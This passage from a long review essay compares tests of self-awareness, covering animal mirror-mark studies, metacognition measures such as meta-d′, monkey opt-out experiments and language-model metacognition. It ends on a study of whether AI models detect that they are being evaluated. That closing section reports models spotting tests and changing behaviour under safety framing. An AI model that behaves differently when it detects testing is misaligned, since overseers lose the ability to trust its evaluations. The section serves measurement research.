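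Birds have produced the same combination of results. In *Carrion crows (Corvus corone corone) fail the mirror mark test yet again* (2020), Brecht, Müller and Nieder found that crows interacted with a mark they could see directly, but that a mirror did not significantly increase their responses to a hidden one.

### Changing the mirror or the mark

A tester who suspects that the apparatus puts animals off can change it. In *Small Mirrors Do the Trick*, Kopp, Ebel and colleagues (2021) tested 47 chimpanzees in German zoos with two kinds of mirror. For an hour on each of two days, the chimpanzees had a mirror about a metre wide, fixed to the outside of their glass. On two further days, the researchers scattered 12 × 8 cm hand mirrors around the enclosure, one for each animal. They counted how often each chimpanzee used a mirror to explore parts of its body it could not otherwise see, without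 marking any of the animals.

The typical chimpanzee spent less than a minute of the two hours interacting with the large mirror, compared with eight minutes for the small ones. Nine chimpanzees, seven of them male, displayed at the large mirror or attacked it, but none did so with a small mirror. Kopp and colleagues think this is because a small mirror does not reflect a whole body, so it looks less like a rival. Competition for the large mirror is unlikely to explain the difference in use, since the space in front of it was empty 73% of the time.

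Kopp and colleagues found that chimpanzees explored themselves significantly more often and for longer with small mirrors than with the large one. More individuals also did so with small mirrors (17, compared with 11), but chance could explain that difference. Eight chimpanzees explored themselves with both kinds, nine only with a small mirror and three only with the large one. An exact test on the 12 that did so with only one kind gives *p* = 0.15.

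Every group had the large mirror first, so the chimpanzees might have done better with the small ones because of practice. Kopp and colleagues argue against this, noting that interest fell from the first session to the second with each kind of mirror. But an animal can lose interest in mirrors while getting better at understanding them. A stronger argument is that most of the chimpanzees had hardly used the large mirror, so they had little chance to practise.

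The study also had no non-reflective objects for comparison. About 90% of the self-exploration involved the face and mouth, which a chimpanzee might touch while examining any new object. The later Arnhem study included transparent pieces of plastic to control for this.

For gorillas, the suspected obstacle is eye contact, which they tend to avoid even with their own reflections. Shillito, Gallup and Beck (1999) therefore tried angled mirrors, which reduce eye contact. Murray and colleagues summarise their four experiments with two gorillas, Mopie and Mandara. After at least 15 hours with the angled mirrors, neither gorilla used them to explore its body or touched the mark. With an ordinary mirror, Mandara touched her marked brow, but not while looking at her reflection. When the researchers left the room and filmed the test, both gorillas touched their marked brows, but not notably more often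 with the mirror than without it. Both were interested in marks on their wrists.

These touches might have been mistaken for passes if there had been no sessions without a mirror for comparison. Angling the mirror to avoid eye contact did not help, so eye contact probably does not fully explain why gorillas fail, although two animals are too few to be sure.

Shumaker and Swartz later trained Mopie to remove dots from his enclosure and from himself, and then to touch a laser dot. He then used a mirror to find and remove a sticker and to touch a laser dot. Shumaker and Swartz argued that the training had given him the motivation he had lacked, while Murray and colleagues object that passing after training is not the same as passing spontaneously. Which side is right depends on what the trainers rewarded. Training could teach an animal the whole response if it rewards touching dots that are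 visible only in the mirror. If the animal is rewarded only for removing dots it can see directly, it gains a reason to remove dots but isn't taught that the mirror shows its own face.

Murray and colleagues scored 21 gorilla studies to see whether poor methods explain the conflicting results. They gave a point for each of up to 15 features, such as anaesthesia, directly visible control marks and the absence of people. Eight of the 15 studies that used a mark test reported that a gorilla touched the mark. Newer studies generally had better methods (the correlation between year and score was 0.55), but studies with better methods did not report more success (the correlation was −0.13). Murray and colleagues conclude that methods do not explain the conflicting results, and suggest that gorillas as a species may not show compelling evidence of self-recognition.

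The scoring is not entirely neutral. Murray and colleagues built their checklist around Suarez and Gallup's study, and Gallup is one of the reviewers. The two highest scores for methods went to that study and to one of the four experiments with Mopie and Mandara, which he also worked on. The review counts those four experiments as separate studies, so two gorillas supply nearly a fifth of the data.

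The reported passes also have problems. Besides the issues with Otto's bottle and Mopie's training, a gorilla called Xebo touched his mark away from the mirror before he touched it in front of the mirror. Researchers have also declined to share the videos of three gorillas that grew up in close contact with people and reportedly passed. A few gorillas may well recognise themselves, but a larger study with good controls would be needed to show it.

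A modified mark test for pig-tailed macaques put the mark on the body rather than the face, so the monkeys did not have to look their reflections in the eye. According to *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?*, two studies that marked monkeys' bodies found no evidence of self-recognition. Researchers also marked marmosets with chocolate paste to make the mark more interesting. The smell of chocolate could have produced a false pass, but the marmosets still did not use the mirror to explore the mark.

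### Marks that animals can feel

A sham mark, which controls for marks that an animal might feel, feels the same as the real mark but is invisible, or nearly so, in the mirror. Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün (2008), in *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)*, used this control with five hand-raised magpies. They put a sticker on each bird's throat, where the bird could not see it directly. The sticker was either brightly coloured or black like the feathers around it, and the cage held either a mirror or a non-reflective plate. Each bird had two 20-minute sessions with each of the four combinations.

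A bird that only felt the sticker should scratch at it equally often in all four conditions. A bird that the mirror made restless should scratch more when the mirror was present, whatever the colour of the sticker. Only a bird that saw the sticker in the mirror should scratch mainly when the sticker was coloured and the mirror was present. Two of the magpies, Gerti and Goldie, did this, and they stopped as soon as the sticker was off. A third bird scratched at the mark only twice, both times in that condition.

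Prior and colleagues based their significance tests on counts of individual actions. A bird often tries several times in a row to remove a sticker, so these actions are not independent and the *p*-values are probably too low. Their conclusion that magpies can recognise themselves depended on two birds in a few sessions, so other researchers needed to repeat the experiment.

Soler, Pérez-Contreras and Peralta-Sánchez (2014), in *Mirror-Mark Tests Performed on Jackdaws Reveal Potential Methodological Problems*, followed almost the same procedure with nine jackdaws, close relatives of magpies. When marked with coloured stickers, the jackdaws tried to reach the mark nine times in front of the mirror and 12 times in front of cardboard. One bird made 14 of the 21 attempts. The jackdaws did not need the mirror to detect the stickers, and Soler and colleagues suggest that the birds felt the stickers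 on their sensitive throat feathers.

However, the jackdaws never tried to reach a black sticker, although it should have felt the same as a coloured one. Some of them may have seen the coloured stickers directly, a possibility that Soler and colleagues also raise. They argue that the stickers made the birds ruffle and shake their feathers more, which would suggest that the birds could feel the stickers. But the increase was significant only with the mirror, where the birds may have been reacting to their reflection, and not with the cardboard. The experiment is good evidence that jackdaws can detect these stickers without a mirror, but not that they do so by touch.

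Other birds clearly can feel stickers. Parishar, Mohapatra and Iyengar (2021), in *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, switched to washable paint after zebra finches removed small stickers from under their beaks within seconds. Soler and colleagues recommend painting the mark with correction fluid, separating the feathers once it dries, and giving a control group only the solvent.

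Touch alone cannot explain the magpie results, because Gerti and Goldie responded much more to coloured stickers than to black ones when the mirror was present. Chance could explain them, and a 2020 replication by Soler and colleagues makes this more likely. As Parishar and colleagues describe it, the magpies in the replication also paid more attention to the mirror than to a non-reflective board, but they performed most of their mark-directed actions in front of the board. These birds grew up in the wild and may have been more nervous during testing than the hand-raised magpies in the original study, but nervousness would not explain why they responded to the mark more without a mirror than with one.

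FORRT's *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed replications of the original study. Both are the same 2020 experiment, listed once as the journal article and once as a copy in a public archive, so they should count as one failure.

Researchers have also trained animals using marks they can feel. Chang and colleagues taught rhesus macaques to connect what they saw in a mirror with what they felt, at first using an irritating laser. The monkeys then passed the mark test. Murray and colleagues give such passes less weight because the monkeys might have felt or smelled the marks. But Ahmad and colleagues point out that the trained macaques also began to use mirrors to groom under their chins and inspect their genitals, without being taught to. This behaviour is better evidence of self-recognition than passing the test,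 because a mark cannot have prompted it.

### Differences in temperament

Of the five magpies, only the three most interested in the mirror ever tried to touch the mark. The other two avoided the side of the cage with the mirror, and one of them, Harvey, attacked his reflection during the mark test. His failure is therefore weak evidence that he couldn't recognise himself. The link between interest and passing is also hard to interpret, because curious birds may learn more about mirrors, or birds that recognise themselves may find mirrors more interesting.

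A genetic difference can help separate self-recognition from temperament, because recognising itself in a mirror cannot change an animal's genes. Ahmad and colleagues report that Mahovetz and colleagues (2016) found a genetic variant that correlated with how chimpanzees interacted with a mirror. The gene they studied, *AVPR1A*, affects the body's response to vasopressin, a hormone involved in social behaviour. Some chimpanzees lack a stretch of DNA near this gene. *Bonobo personality traits are heritable* (Staes, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) cites other research linking the missing stretch to lower sociability and higher anxiety. An anxious chimpanzee might threaten or avoid its reflection whether or not it recognised itself, so a gene could influence behaviour at the mirror through temperament alone.

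Genotype would still be a poor substitute for measuring temperament. If the variant correlates 0.20 with anxiety, for example, holding the variant constant removes only 4% of the variation in anxiety (0.20²). *Personality in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* also reports that the gene's association with personality differs between males and females, so an analysis that combined the sexes could miss it.

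### The Kenyan children who did not touch the mark

Broesch and colleagues (2011) gave the mark test to children in several countries, and only two of 82 in rural Kenya passed. The sample is large enough that chance does not explain the low pass rate (95% interval about 0.3% to 8.5%). Few researchers would conclude that the other 80 children lacked self-awareness. Kopp and colleagues even cite the study to support the claim that people across cultures recognise their reflections.

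One motivational explanation is that the children recognised themselves but did not think they should touch the mark. An adult was present when it appeared, and a child who has learned to wait for adults' instructions might leave it alone. A child might also not care about having something on their face.

The main cultural alternative explanation is that the children had little experience of mirrors, so they might not have known how a mirror works or what their faces normally looked like. Parishar and colleagues mention both cultural differences and early exposure to mirrors as possible causes. However, Kopp and colleagues cite earlier research in which parenting affected when children began to recognise themselves, but familiarity with mirrors did not.

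A mark that the children can see without a mirror would help to separate these explanations. If they also ignored a sticker on the back of the hand, obedience or indifference would more likely explain their behaviour. If they removed the sticker but ignored the mark on the face, the problem would more likely involve the mirror, and practice with mirrors should raise the pass rate. Parishar and colleagues report that very few of the children oriented towards the mark. This slightly favours the mirror explanation, although a shy child might also do nothing.

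A test that nearly everyone fails also cannot provide much evidence of convergent validity. If half of the same 82 children passed a body-as-obstacle test, the correlation between the two tests could be at most 0.16 by the formula given earlier for pass-or-fail tests, however well each test measured self-awareness.

### What a motivation score would have to measure

Most researchers who use directly visible marks report only whether the animals as a group responded to them, but a matrix needs individual scores. Imagine that a tester gives 100 chimpanzees a mark on the wrist and another on the brow. Sixty touch the wrist mark, and 30 of these also touch the brow mark in front of the mirror. Of the 40 that ignore the wrist mark, only two touch the one on the brow. The correlation between the two responses is:

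(30 × 38 − 30 × 2) ÷ √(60 × 40 × 32 × 68) = 1,080 ÷ 2,285 = 0.47

In this colony, the mark test would correlate with interest in marks about as strongly as expected with another good test of self-awareness. The tester could reduce this problem by comparing self-awareness tests only among the 60 chimpanzees that touched the wrist mark, half of which passed the mark test.

The motivation score should measure willingness to give the particular response that counts as a pass, such as touching dye or, for a language model, talking about itself. A chimpanzee that works for an hour at a locked box may still not mind having dye on its brow. Time spent at a mirror is not a good measure either, because an animal that recognises itself has an extra reason to keep looking.

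A tester would also need a second method of measuring the same motivation, such as counting how often the animal picks stickers off objects in its enclosure. Repeated sessions would make both scores more reliable. Previous exposure to the laser had no detectable effect on how often the baboons touched the dot, so testers may be able to repeat the visible-mark test without the animals losing interest.

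Attention needs a separate score, but researchers who test children usually just set a minimum amount of looking. Kristen-Antonow and colleagues made sure that each toddler looked into the mirror at least three times, once for two seconds or more, both before and after the marking. If necessary, the experimenter moved a puppet between the child and the mirror. *Just Before I Recognize Myself* describes a similar requirement, which led the researchers to exclude two infants. Such a minimum prevents some false failures, but it doesn't distinguish a child who glances at the mirror from one who studies it. Measuring how long each child watches a video of another child would give a graded score that doesn't depend on self-recognition.

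None of these studies included a motivation score in a matrix. Ahmad and colleagues had the most suitable data, with touch rates for visible and mirror-only marks from dozens of baboons, but the baboons almost never touched the mirror-only marks, so the two rates could not be meaningfully correlated. Chimpanzees are better candidates because some pass and others fail. If interest in marks correlates with passing as strongly as in the invented colony, testing about 33 chimpanzees would give an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

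## Separating awareness of one's own knowledge from skill at the task

Confidence and opt-out tests have an advantage over the mark test because the tester can measure the main confounding trait, skill at the task, from the same trials and try to remove its effect from the score.

These tests concern metacognition, which means knowing about one's own knowledge. Someone could do well on them and still fail the mark test.

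### Why good calibration is not enough

A subject is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A student who answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and states 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but the ratings don't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. The student may only know their usual mark. A classmate also gets 70 right, but states 90% confidence on each right answer and 80% on each wrong one. These ratings distinguish every right answer from every wrong one, even though the classmate is overconfident, with an average rating of 87%.

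The overconfident classmate has perfect metacognitive sensitivity, which some researchers call resolution, and the perfectly calibrated student has none. *What are the neural correlates of meta-cognition and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease?* makes the same distinction for patients' judgements of their own memory. A tester who reports only calibration could credit any animal or language model with self-knowledge when it has only learned its average score.

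The usual measure of sensitivity is the area under the confidence curve. For each level of confidence, the tester plots the share of right answers at or above that level against the share of wrong answers at or above it. The area under the resulting curve is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for the student who always says 70% and 1 for the classmate. With only two levels of confidence, the calculation is short. If a student is highly confident about 49 of 70 right answers (70%) and 9 of 30 wrong ones (30%), the area is:

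(1 + 0.70 − 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.70

### Taking skill out of the score

The area depends on skill as well as metacognition. Two hypothetical subjects take a test with two options per question. Each can tell exactly which answers it knows and which it is guessing, and gives high confidence only to those it knows.

| | Known | Guessed right | Guessed wrong | High confidence when right | High confidence when wrong | Area |
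|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled subject | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0.94 |
| Unskilled subject | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 0.67 |

The area under the type 2 ROC curve measures how well a subject's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. If a skilled and an unskilled subject are both perfectly aware of what they know, the unskilled subject still scores much lower, because they guess more often and nobody can tell which guesses will turn out right. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, gives this as the reason the area cannot separate metacognition from skill.

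Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau devised the standard correction. It uses signal detection theory, which treats every trial as noisy evidence for one of two options. Skill is *d*′, the distance between the evidence for the two options in units of the noise. For a subject that favours neither option, a *d*′ of 0 means 50% right, 1 means 69% and 2 means 84%. Their measure, meta-*d*′, is the *d*′ an ideal observer would need to produce the subject's confidence ratings. An ideal observer bases its confidence on the same evidence as its answer, with no added noise.

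Here is an invented subject that gets 84% right, beside two ideal observers:

| | *d*′ | Highly confident when right | Highly confident when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 2 | 59% | 36% |
| Ideal observer with the same skill | 2 | 59% | 14% |
| Ideal observer with less skill | 1 | 59% | 36% |

The subject's ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a *d*′ of 1, so its meta-*d*′ is 1. Metacognitive efficiency is meta-*d*′ divided by *d*′, which here is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Another subject with a *d*′ of 1 and a meta-*d*′ of 0.9 would have slightly lower metacognitive sensitivity but a much higher efficiency of 0.9.

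### How much skill is left

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures using data from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments in which people rate their own answers. In three datasets with a total of 970 participants, he compared scores on easier and harder versions of the same visual task. Making the task easier raised meta-*d*′ by 2.47 standard deviations and the area under the curve by 2.29. Efficiency, which divides meta-*d*′ by *d*′, fell by 0.18. Subtracting *d*′ from meta-*d*′ gave a score that was more affected by difficulty, falling by 0.58.

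Dividing by *d*′ therefore removes most of the effect of an easier task, and slightly overcorrects. For a matrix of correlations, it matters more whether dividing also removes differences in skill between people. Guggenmos examined this with data from the same database, which then held 6,912 participants. Because efficiency has *d*′ as its denominator, a lucky run that raises *d*′ also lowers efficiency. He avoided this problem by calculating skill from one half of each person's trials and efficiency from the other half.

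Efficiency still fell by 0.08 for each additional unit of *d*′ (*p* = 0.010). Typical efficiency in the database is about 0.8, so a person who gets 84% right would have an efficiency score about a tenth lower than someone with the same metacognitive ability who gets 69% right. Taking the logarithm of efficiency removed the linear trend, but a weak negative rank correlation remained. Guggenmos concludes that no current measure is independent of skill.

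This bias is small and may well work against a false finding of convergent validity. If better performers on the confidence task also do better on a body-as-obstacle test because of their general ability, the bias would lower their efficiency scores and make the two tests look less related. A tester with thousands of subjects should still control for *d*′, again estimated from separate trials.

Skilled people may really be better at judging their own answers, as Guggenmos points out, since cognitive abilities tend to correlate. If so, controlling for skill would remove some real differences in metacognition.

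### What efficiency costs in reliability

Efficiency combines two noisy measurements, so measuring it reliably takes many trials. Rahnev compared odd-numbered trials with even-numbered ones and found that all 17 of his measures gave consistent results at 100 trials, with correlations averaging 0.86. At 50 trials, the average was only 0.42. Guggenmos, whose data mixed many kinds of experiment, found lower consistency for efficiency, at 0.6 or below with fewer than 400 trials and about 0.85 with 600 to 800.

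Agreement between days was much worse. Rahnev had one suitable dataset, in which 70 people took the same test on six days. The reliability of efficiency from one day to another was 0.16 with 50 trials a day, 0.23 with 100 and 0.42 with 400, compared with 0.84 for *d*′ with 400 trials. A person's efficiency on one day is therefore a poor guide to their efficiency on another, at least in this task.

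Suppose that efficiency has a true correlation of 0.60 with another self-awareness test, whose reliability is 0.80, and that the tester gives the two tests on different days. With 400 confidence trials per person, the expected correlation is:

0.60 × √(0.42 × 0.80) = 0.35

With 100 trials, the correlation is 0.26. To have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation, the tester would need about 63 people in the first case and 116 in the second.

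The measures with no correction for skill were more reliable between days. The most reliable, the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers, reached 0.75 with 400 trials. But part of that reliability may come from skill, which is also stable. A tester who chose the most reliable measure could therefore end up partly measuring skill, which the correction was meant to remove.

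Some design choices can make these measures more reliable. Rahnev recommends at least 400 trials per person for research on individual differences. Guggenmos recommends a task that subjects get right about 80% of the time, because metacognitive efficiency becomes erratic as performance approaches chance. In his analysis, average reliability was 0.83 in studies where people gave their answer and confidence in a single response, and 0.51 in studies where they rated their confidence afterwards.

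### Confidence that depends on the question

Both researchers also warn against mixing easy and hard trials. Suppose a test has 500 easy questions, of which a subject gets 95% right, and 500 hard ones, of which it gets 55% right. The subject gives high confidence to every easy question and low confidence to every hard one, and knows nothing else about its answers. It therefore gives high confidence to 475 of its 750 right answers and 25 of its 250 wrong ones.

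The area under the curve is 0.77 overall but exactly 0.5 within each set of questions, because the subject's ratings reflect only which questions looked hard. The correction for skill makes this problem more obvious but does not solve it. Overall, the subject is right 75% of the time, which corresponds to a *d*′ of 1.35. An ideal observer would need a *d*′ of about 2.45 to produce ratings this informative, so the subject's efficiency is 1.8, more than twice the typical human value.

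Robert Hampton, a psychologist who studies memory in monkeys, calls this kind of information public because an outside observer could use it just as well. Private information is available only to the subject. If a friend asks whether you can answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can both predict your success about equally well from your training. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of a particular book, you have to search your memory, which your colleague cannot do for you.

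In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), Hampton asked whether the many positive results with animals are converging evidence for one ability or the product of several mechanisms. He considered three explanations that need no introspection:

- The animal has learned that certain stimuli or conditions usually lead to failure, and avoids them.
- It has learned that its own hesitation usually comes before an error. An observer with a stopwatch could use the same cue.
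- Opting out and answering are available at the same time, and compete. When the animal has no strong urge to give a particular answer, the other response wins by default.

The first metacognition experiment with an animal was open to all of these alternative explanations. A dolphin had to press one paddle for a 2,100 Hz tone and another for any lower tone. It could also press a third paddle to swap the trial for an easy one, and it did so mostly for tones just below 2,100 Hz. But those tones were always the hard ones, so the dolphin could have learned to avoid that range of frequencies. It also wavered on hard trials, and all three paddles were available at the same time.

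This table gives Hampton's verdicts on seven experiments or groups of experiments:

| Experiment | Learned stimuli or conditions | Own hesitation | Competing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin opting out of tone judgements | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys opting out of judgements of dot density | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys opting out of memory tests on a list of shapes | No | Possible | Possible |
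| Apes and monkeys looking into tubes for hidden food | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Rats opting out before a test on durations | Possible | Unlikely | No |
| Monkeys betting on their answers | No | Possible | No |
| Monkeys opting out before a memory test | No | Unlikely | No |

Introspection could explain every row, and it is hard to explain them all with any one of the other explanations. This supports introspection only modestly, because different animals may solve different tasks in different ways.

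The last row is Hampton's own 2001 study. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, chose between taking a memory test, with a good reward for success, and accepting a smaller guaranteed reward. It had to choose before the test appeared, so it could not base its choice on the test options or on its own hesitation over them. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had accepted than on tests they had to take. When the experimenter showed no picture, they declined the great majority of tests. Hampton tentatively concluded that introspection was the most likely explanation. The study had two monkeys, one of which did not meet the criteria in every condition.

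### Testing rival explanations against each other

Hampton and his colleagues later put seven explanations to the test together. Basile, Schroeder and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys*, used a computer version of the tubes experiment. In the original, monkeys usually reached for food at once if they had seen where the experimenter put it, and looked down the tubes first if they had not. In the computer version, a monkey could take a memory test immediately or see the answer again beforehand. The explanations differ in what should make it look again:

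| Explanation | When the monkey should look again |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cues | When it has hesitated or wavered |
| Rote learning | On the types of trial where training rewarded looking |
| Violated expectation | After something unusual, even if it remembers the answer |
| Competing responses | When no strong urge to answer gets in the way |
| General search habit | Whenever the answer is out of sight, whatever it remembers |
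| Posture | When its body is no longer turned towards the answer |
| Memory monitoring | When its memory of the answer is weak |

Basile and colleagues repeatedly found evidence for memory monitoring and none for the other six explanations. The monkeys asked to see the answer when their memory was poor, whether because of natural variation or because the researchers had weakened it. There was also limited evidence that the monkeys monitored how easily an answer came to mind. Finding no evidence for a rival explanation does not prove it false, especially with the small groups usual in monkey research. But a rival explanation that works for only one task is much less convincing when the monkeys succeed under conditions designed to rule it out.

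The monkeys may still be monitoring something quite simple. Hampton distinguishes between detecting that a memory is present, judging how vivid it is, and recalling the moment of seeing the picture. Any of these would let a monkey decline tests it would probably fail, but detecting a memory would involve much less self-awareness than recalling a past experience.

*Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* describes a similar test in the field, which varied the effort of looking and the value of the food. Monkeys knew where the food was in the obvious condition but had to look to find out in the ambiguous one. If looking were a learned habit, extra effort should either make no difference or reduce looking equally in both conditions. If competition between responses were the cause, more valuable food should reduce looking in the obvious condition, because the monkeys would be keener to grab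 it. Nine monkeys behaved as though they were monitoring their knowledge. When looking took more effort, five of the nine looked less if they didn't need to but kept looking if they did. The reduction was statistically significant in three. The monkeys varied so much that a group average would have hidden most of the relevant evidence.

Training is another possible source of the behaviour. Rosati and Santos (2016), in *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, avoided it by giving each of 120 monkeys a single decision about where to look for food. More of them checked before choosing when they had not seen where the food went. No monkey could have learned over repeated trials that checking helps. But one decision per animal cannot give a reliable score for any individual, so this design is not useful for a matrix.

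Monkeys also use public cues. Ferrigno et al. (2019) found that monkeys' confidence, like that of humans, depends partly on conspicuous features of the stimulus and can be wrong as a result. Relying on such cues therefore does not show that a subject lacks metacognition. A tester can measure how much these cues affect confidence by changing a feature such as brightness or size without changing the difficulty of the task.

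### Whether the skill transfers to new tasks

Changing the stimuli should confuse an animal that has only learned which ones to avoid, but not one that monitors its own uncertainty. Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007) trained monkeys to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks and then gave them a memory task. As *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes it, a monkey saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. Before learning whether it was right, it touched one of two icons. The high-confidence icon brought a large reward after a right answer and nothing after a wrong one, and the low-confidence icon always brought a small reward. The monkeys chose high confidence more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

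This transfer rules out learned avoidance of particular stimuli, but Kornell and colleagues' monkeys could still have used their own hesitation as a cue for betting, because slow answers are likely to be wrong in any task. The monkeys were slower both when they were wrong and when they placed small bets. The simplest check would be to compare bets among trials with similar response times. If the monkeys still bet more on right answers, hesitation alone cannot explain their betting.

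Hampton's laboratory tried a longer series of transfers. Brown (2015), in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, describes six experiments with a group of 12 monkeys. On each trial of the first experiment, a monkey had to find a target among three identical distractors of a different size. The trials had five levels of difficulty, and on the hardest trials of the final phase the distractors were identical to the target. The monkey could also opt out. The next experiments changed the relevant feature to brightness, then arc length, then rotation. The last two used memory tests, and in the final one the monkeys had to choose whether to opt out before the test appeared. Their behavior when a task is new matters most, because with enough practice they could learn afresh which stimuli to avoid.

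*An assessment of domain-general metacognitive responding in rhesus monkeys* (Brown, Templer and Hampton, 2016) reports reliable transfer to the rotation task but only a trend towards transfer to the brightness and arc tasks. Results for transfer from perceptual to memory tasks were mixed. The monkeys may have gradually learned to use a general feeling of uncertainty. They may also have become familiar with being moved to new tasks, or have relied on hesitation in all the perceptual tasks.

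In a more recent study, *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, six monkeys judged their memory accurately both before and during the test. This makes it less likely that such judgments depend on the test display.

Transfer is also not enough to show convergent validity, because the animals that do best on one task may not do best on the other. With 12 monkeys, a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between scores on two tasks only if the true correlation were about 0.73 or higher.

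Even smaller groups can supply precise scores for each animal. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* measured efficiency in four monkeys over 20 days, in a perceptual task and a memory task. The monkeys showed their confidence by time wagering, which means staking waiting time on their answers. All four had efficiency reliably above zero in both tasks, so their confidence carried some information about their accuracy, but that information could also have come from public cues. The researchers also estimated efficiency with a hierarchical method, which uses the whole group's data to stabilize each individual score. In Guggenmos's analysis of people, scores from this method depended more on skill than the ordinary ratio did.

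### Language models that act on their confidence

A language model will state its confidence if asked, but the number may just reflect phrasing it learned in training. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore adapted the approach of animal researchers and tested whether models can use knowledge of their internal states to make better decisions. One type of experiment tested whether models can judge how likely they are to answer factual and reasoning questions correctly, and act on that judgement. The other tested whether they can predict their own answers and use those predictions.

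A simple test of awareness of one's own knowledge might let a model either answer a question or pass it to a partner that is right 60% of the time. A model that can accurately estimate its chance of being right should pass the question to the partner when that chance is below 60%.

Ackerman found increasingly strong evidence for both abilities in leading models released since early 2024. The abilities were limited in resolution, appeared only in some contexts, and seemed different in kind from those of humans. He also analysed the probabilities that models assign to possible next words or parts of words. The results suggest that models have an internal signal that could inform their decisions about their own knowledge.

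Testing decisions instead of stated confidence keeps learned habits of wording from affecting the score, but skill still affects it. Suppose the two subjects who knew exactly when they were guessing could skip every guess. The skilled subject's accuracy would rise 10 percentage points, from 90% to 100%, and the unskilled subject's would rise 40, from 60% to 100%. The gain from skipping therefore favours the unskilled subject, whereas the area under the confidence curve favoured the skilled one, even though their self-knowledge is the same. Newer models generally answer more questions correctly, and this could exaggerate or conceal an improvement in metacognition, depending on the score used.

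A tester can reduce this problem by choosing questions that each model gets right about equally often, say 75% of the time. The tester should use one set of attempts to choose the questions and another to calculate the score, because otherwise some questions will qualify through luck. Models can answer thousands of questions, so it is easier to collect many trials from them than from people or monkeys. But meta-*d*′ in its usual form applies only to questions with two options. With open questions, a tester can compare areas under the curve at matched accuracy.

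The tester also needs to control for question difficulty, because a model could decide whether to answer by how hard a question looks, as the subject with 500 easy and 500 hard questions did. An obscure date or a long calculation looks hard to any well-read observer. To measure this kind of difficulty, the tester can record what share of other models get each question right, and then look only at questions with a similar share, such as those that about half get right. If the model is right on 70% of the ones it chooses to answer and would have been right on only 40% of the ones it skips, its decisions depend on something more specific to itself than how hard the question looks.

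Ackerman's analysis of model probabilities needs the same control. On hard questions, a model tends to spread its probabilities over several answers. Hard questions also tend to look hard, so the probabilities could predict which questions the model passes on even if it never used them to decide. Altering a model's internal state directly and checking whether its reports change to match, as concept-injection experiments try to do, would provide stronger evidence.

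The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) concludes that the extent of LLMs' metacognitive abilities remains unclear, and that models may be simulating memorised patterns instead of monitoring themselves. Controlling for question difficulty helps test this possibility, because human-written text contains many clues about which questions are hard in general but far fewer about which ones a particular new model will get wrong.

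## Checking that different AI tests agree and do not just measure prompt format

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) checked whether different tests of evaluation awareness agree across 37 open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. Evaluation awareness is only a small part of self-awareness, but it is convenient for comparing tests because every prompt is labeled, so researchers can mark each answer right or wrong.

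In this kind of comparison, each model takes the place of one child or chimpanzee. The methods can differ more than they do with animals. A researcher can ask a model about itself, ask the same question in another format, watch what the model does, or look for the information in the model's internal activity without asking anything.

### Six tests of evaluation awareness

Nayan and colleagues tested at least 32 of the models in each of six ways:

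| Test | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Transcript detection | How well the model's judgements separate chat transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use (500 in all) |
| Format-controlled detection | The same ability, using prompts in which format gives no reliable clue |
| Internal probe | How well a simple classifier can separate the two kinds of prompt using the model's internal activity |
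| Reworded questions | How much accuracy changes when the wording changes, on 400 questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset about whether developers are overseeing the model |
| Notice of testing | How much transcript detection changes when the instructions tell the model that it is being tested |
| Safety framing | How much the model's willingness to answer harmful requests depends on how the prompt describes the situation |

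Like the scores for confidence ratings, the detection scores are areas under the curve, where chance is 0.5. They measure how well a model separates tests from real use. On the transcripts, the best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Twenty-four of the 37 models did significantly better than chance.

The researchers took one score per model from each test and calculated Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, for all 15 pairs of tests. Only one correlation was significant at the 0.05 level. If none of the tests were related, chance would produce 0.75 significant correlations on average (15 × 0.05).

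Models that were better at detecting tests in transcripts were not better at it when the researchers controlled the format (correlation −0.18, 95% interval about −0.50 to 0.18). Their internal activity did not separate tests from real use more clearly either (correlation −0.11, 95% interval about −0.43 to 0.24). These intervals seem to rule out even moderate agreement. Noise in the transcript scores is unlikely to explain the lack of agreement, because 381 of the 666 pairs of models differed significantly on that test.

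The exception was a correlation of −0.79 between transcript detection and safety framing. Models that were better at spotting tests changed their answers less when the prompt described a harmful request as hypothetical, real or graded. This does not look like agreement between two tests of evaluation awareness, because a model that notices tests and behaves differently in them should be affected more when a prompt says that someone will grade the response.

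A third property could produce both results. Model size is an unlikely candidate because the correlation was still −0.77 with the number of parameters held constant. The correlation was also −0.74 among only the instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. General capability is harder to rule out because models of the same size can differ widely in what they can do.

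### Few models, and many of them related

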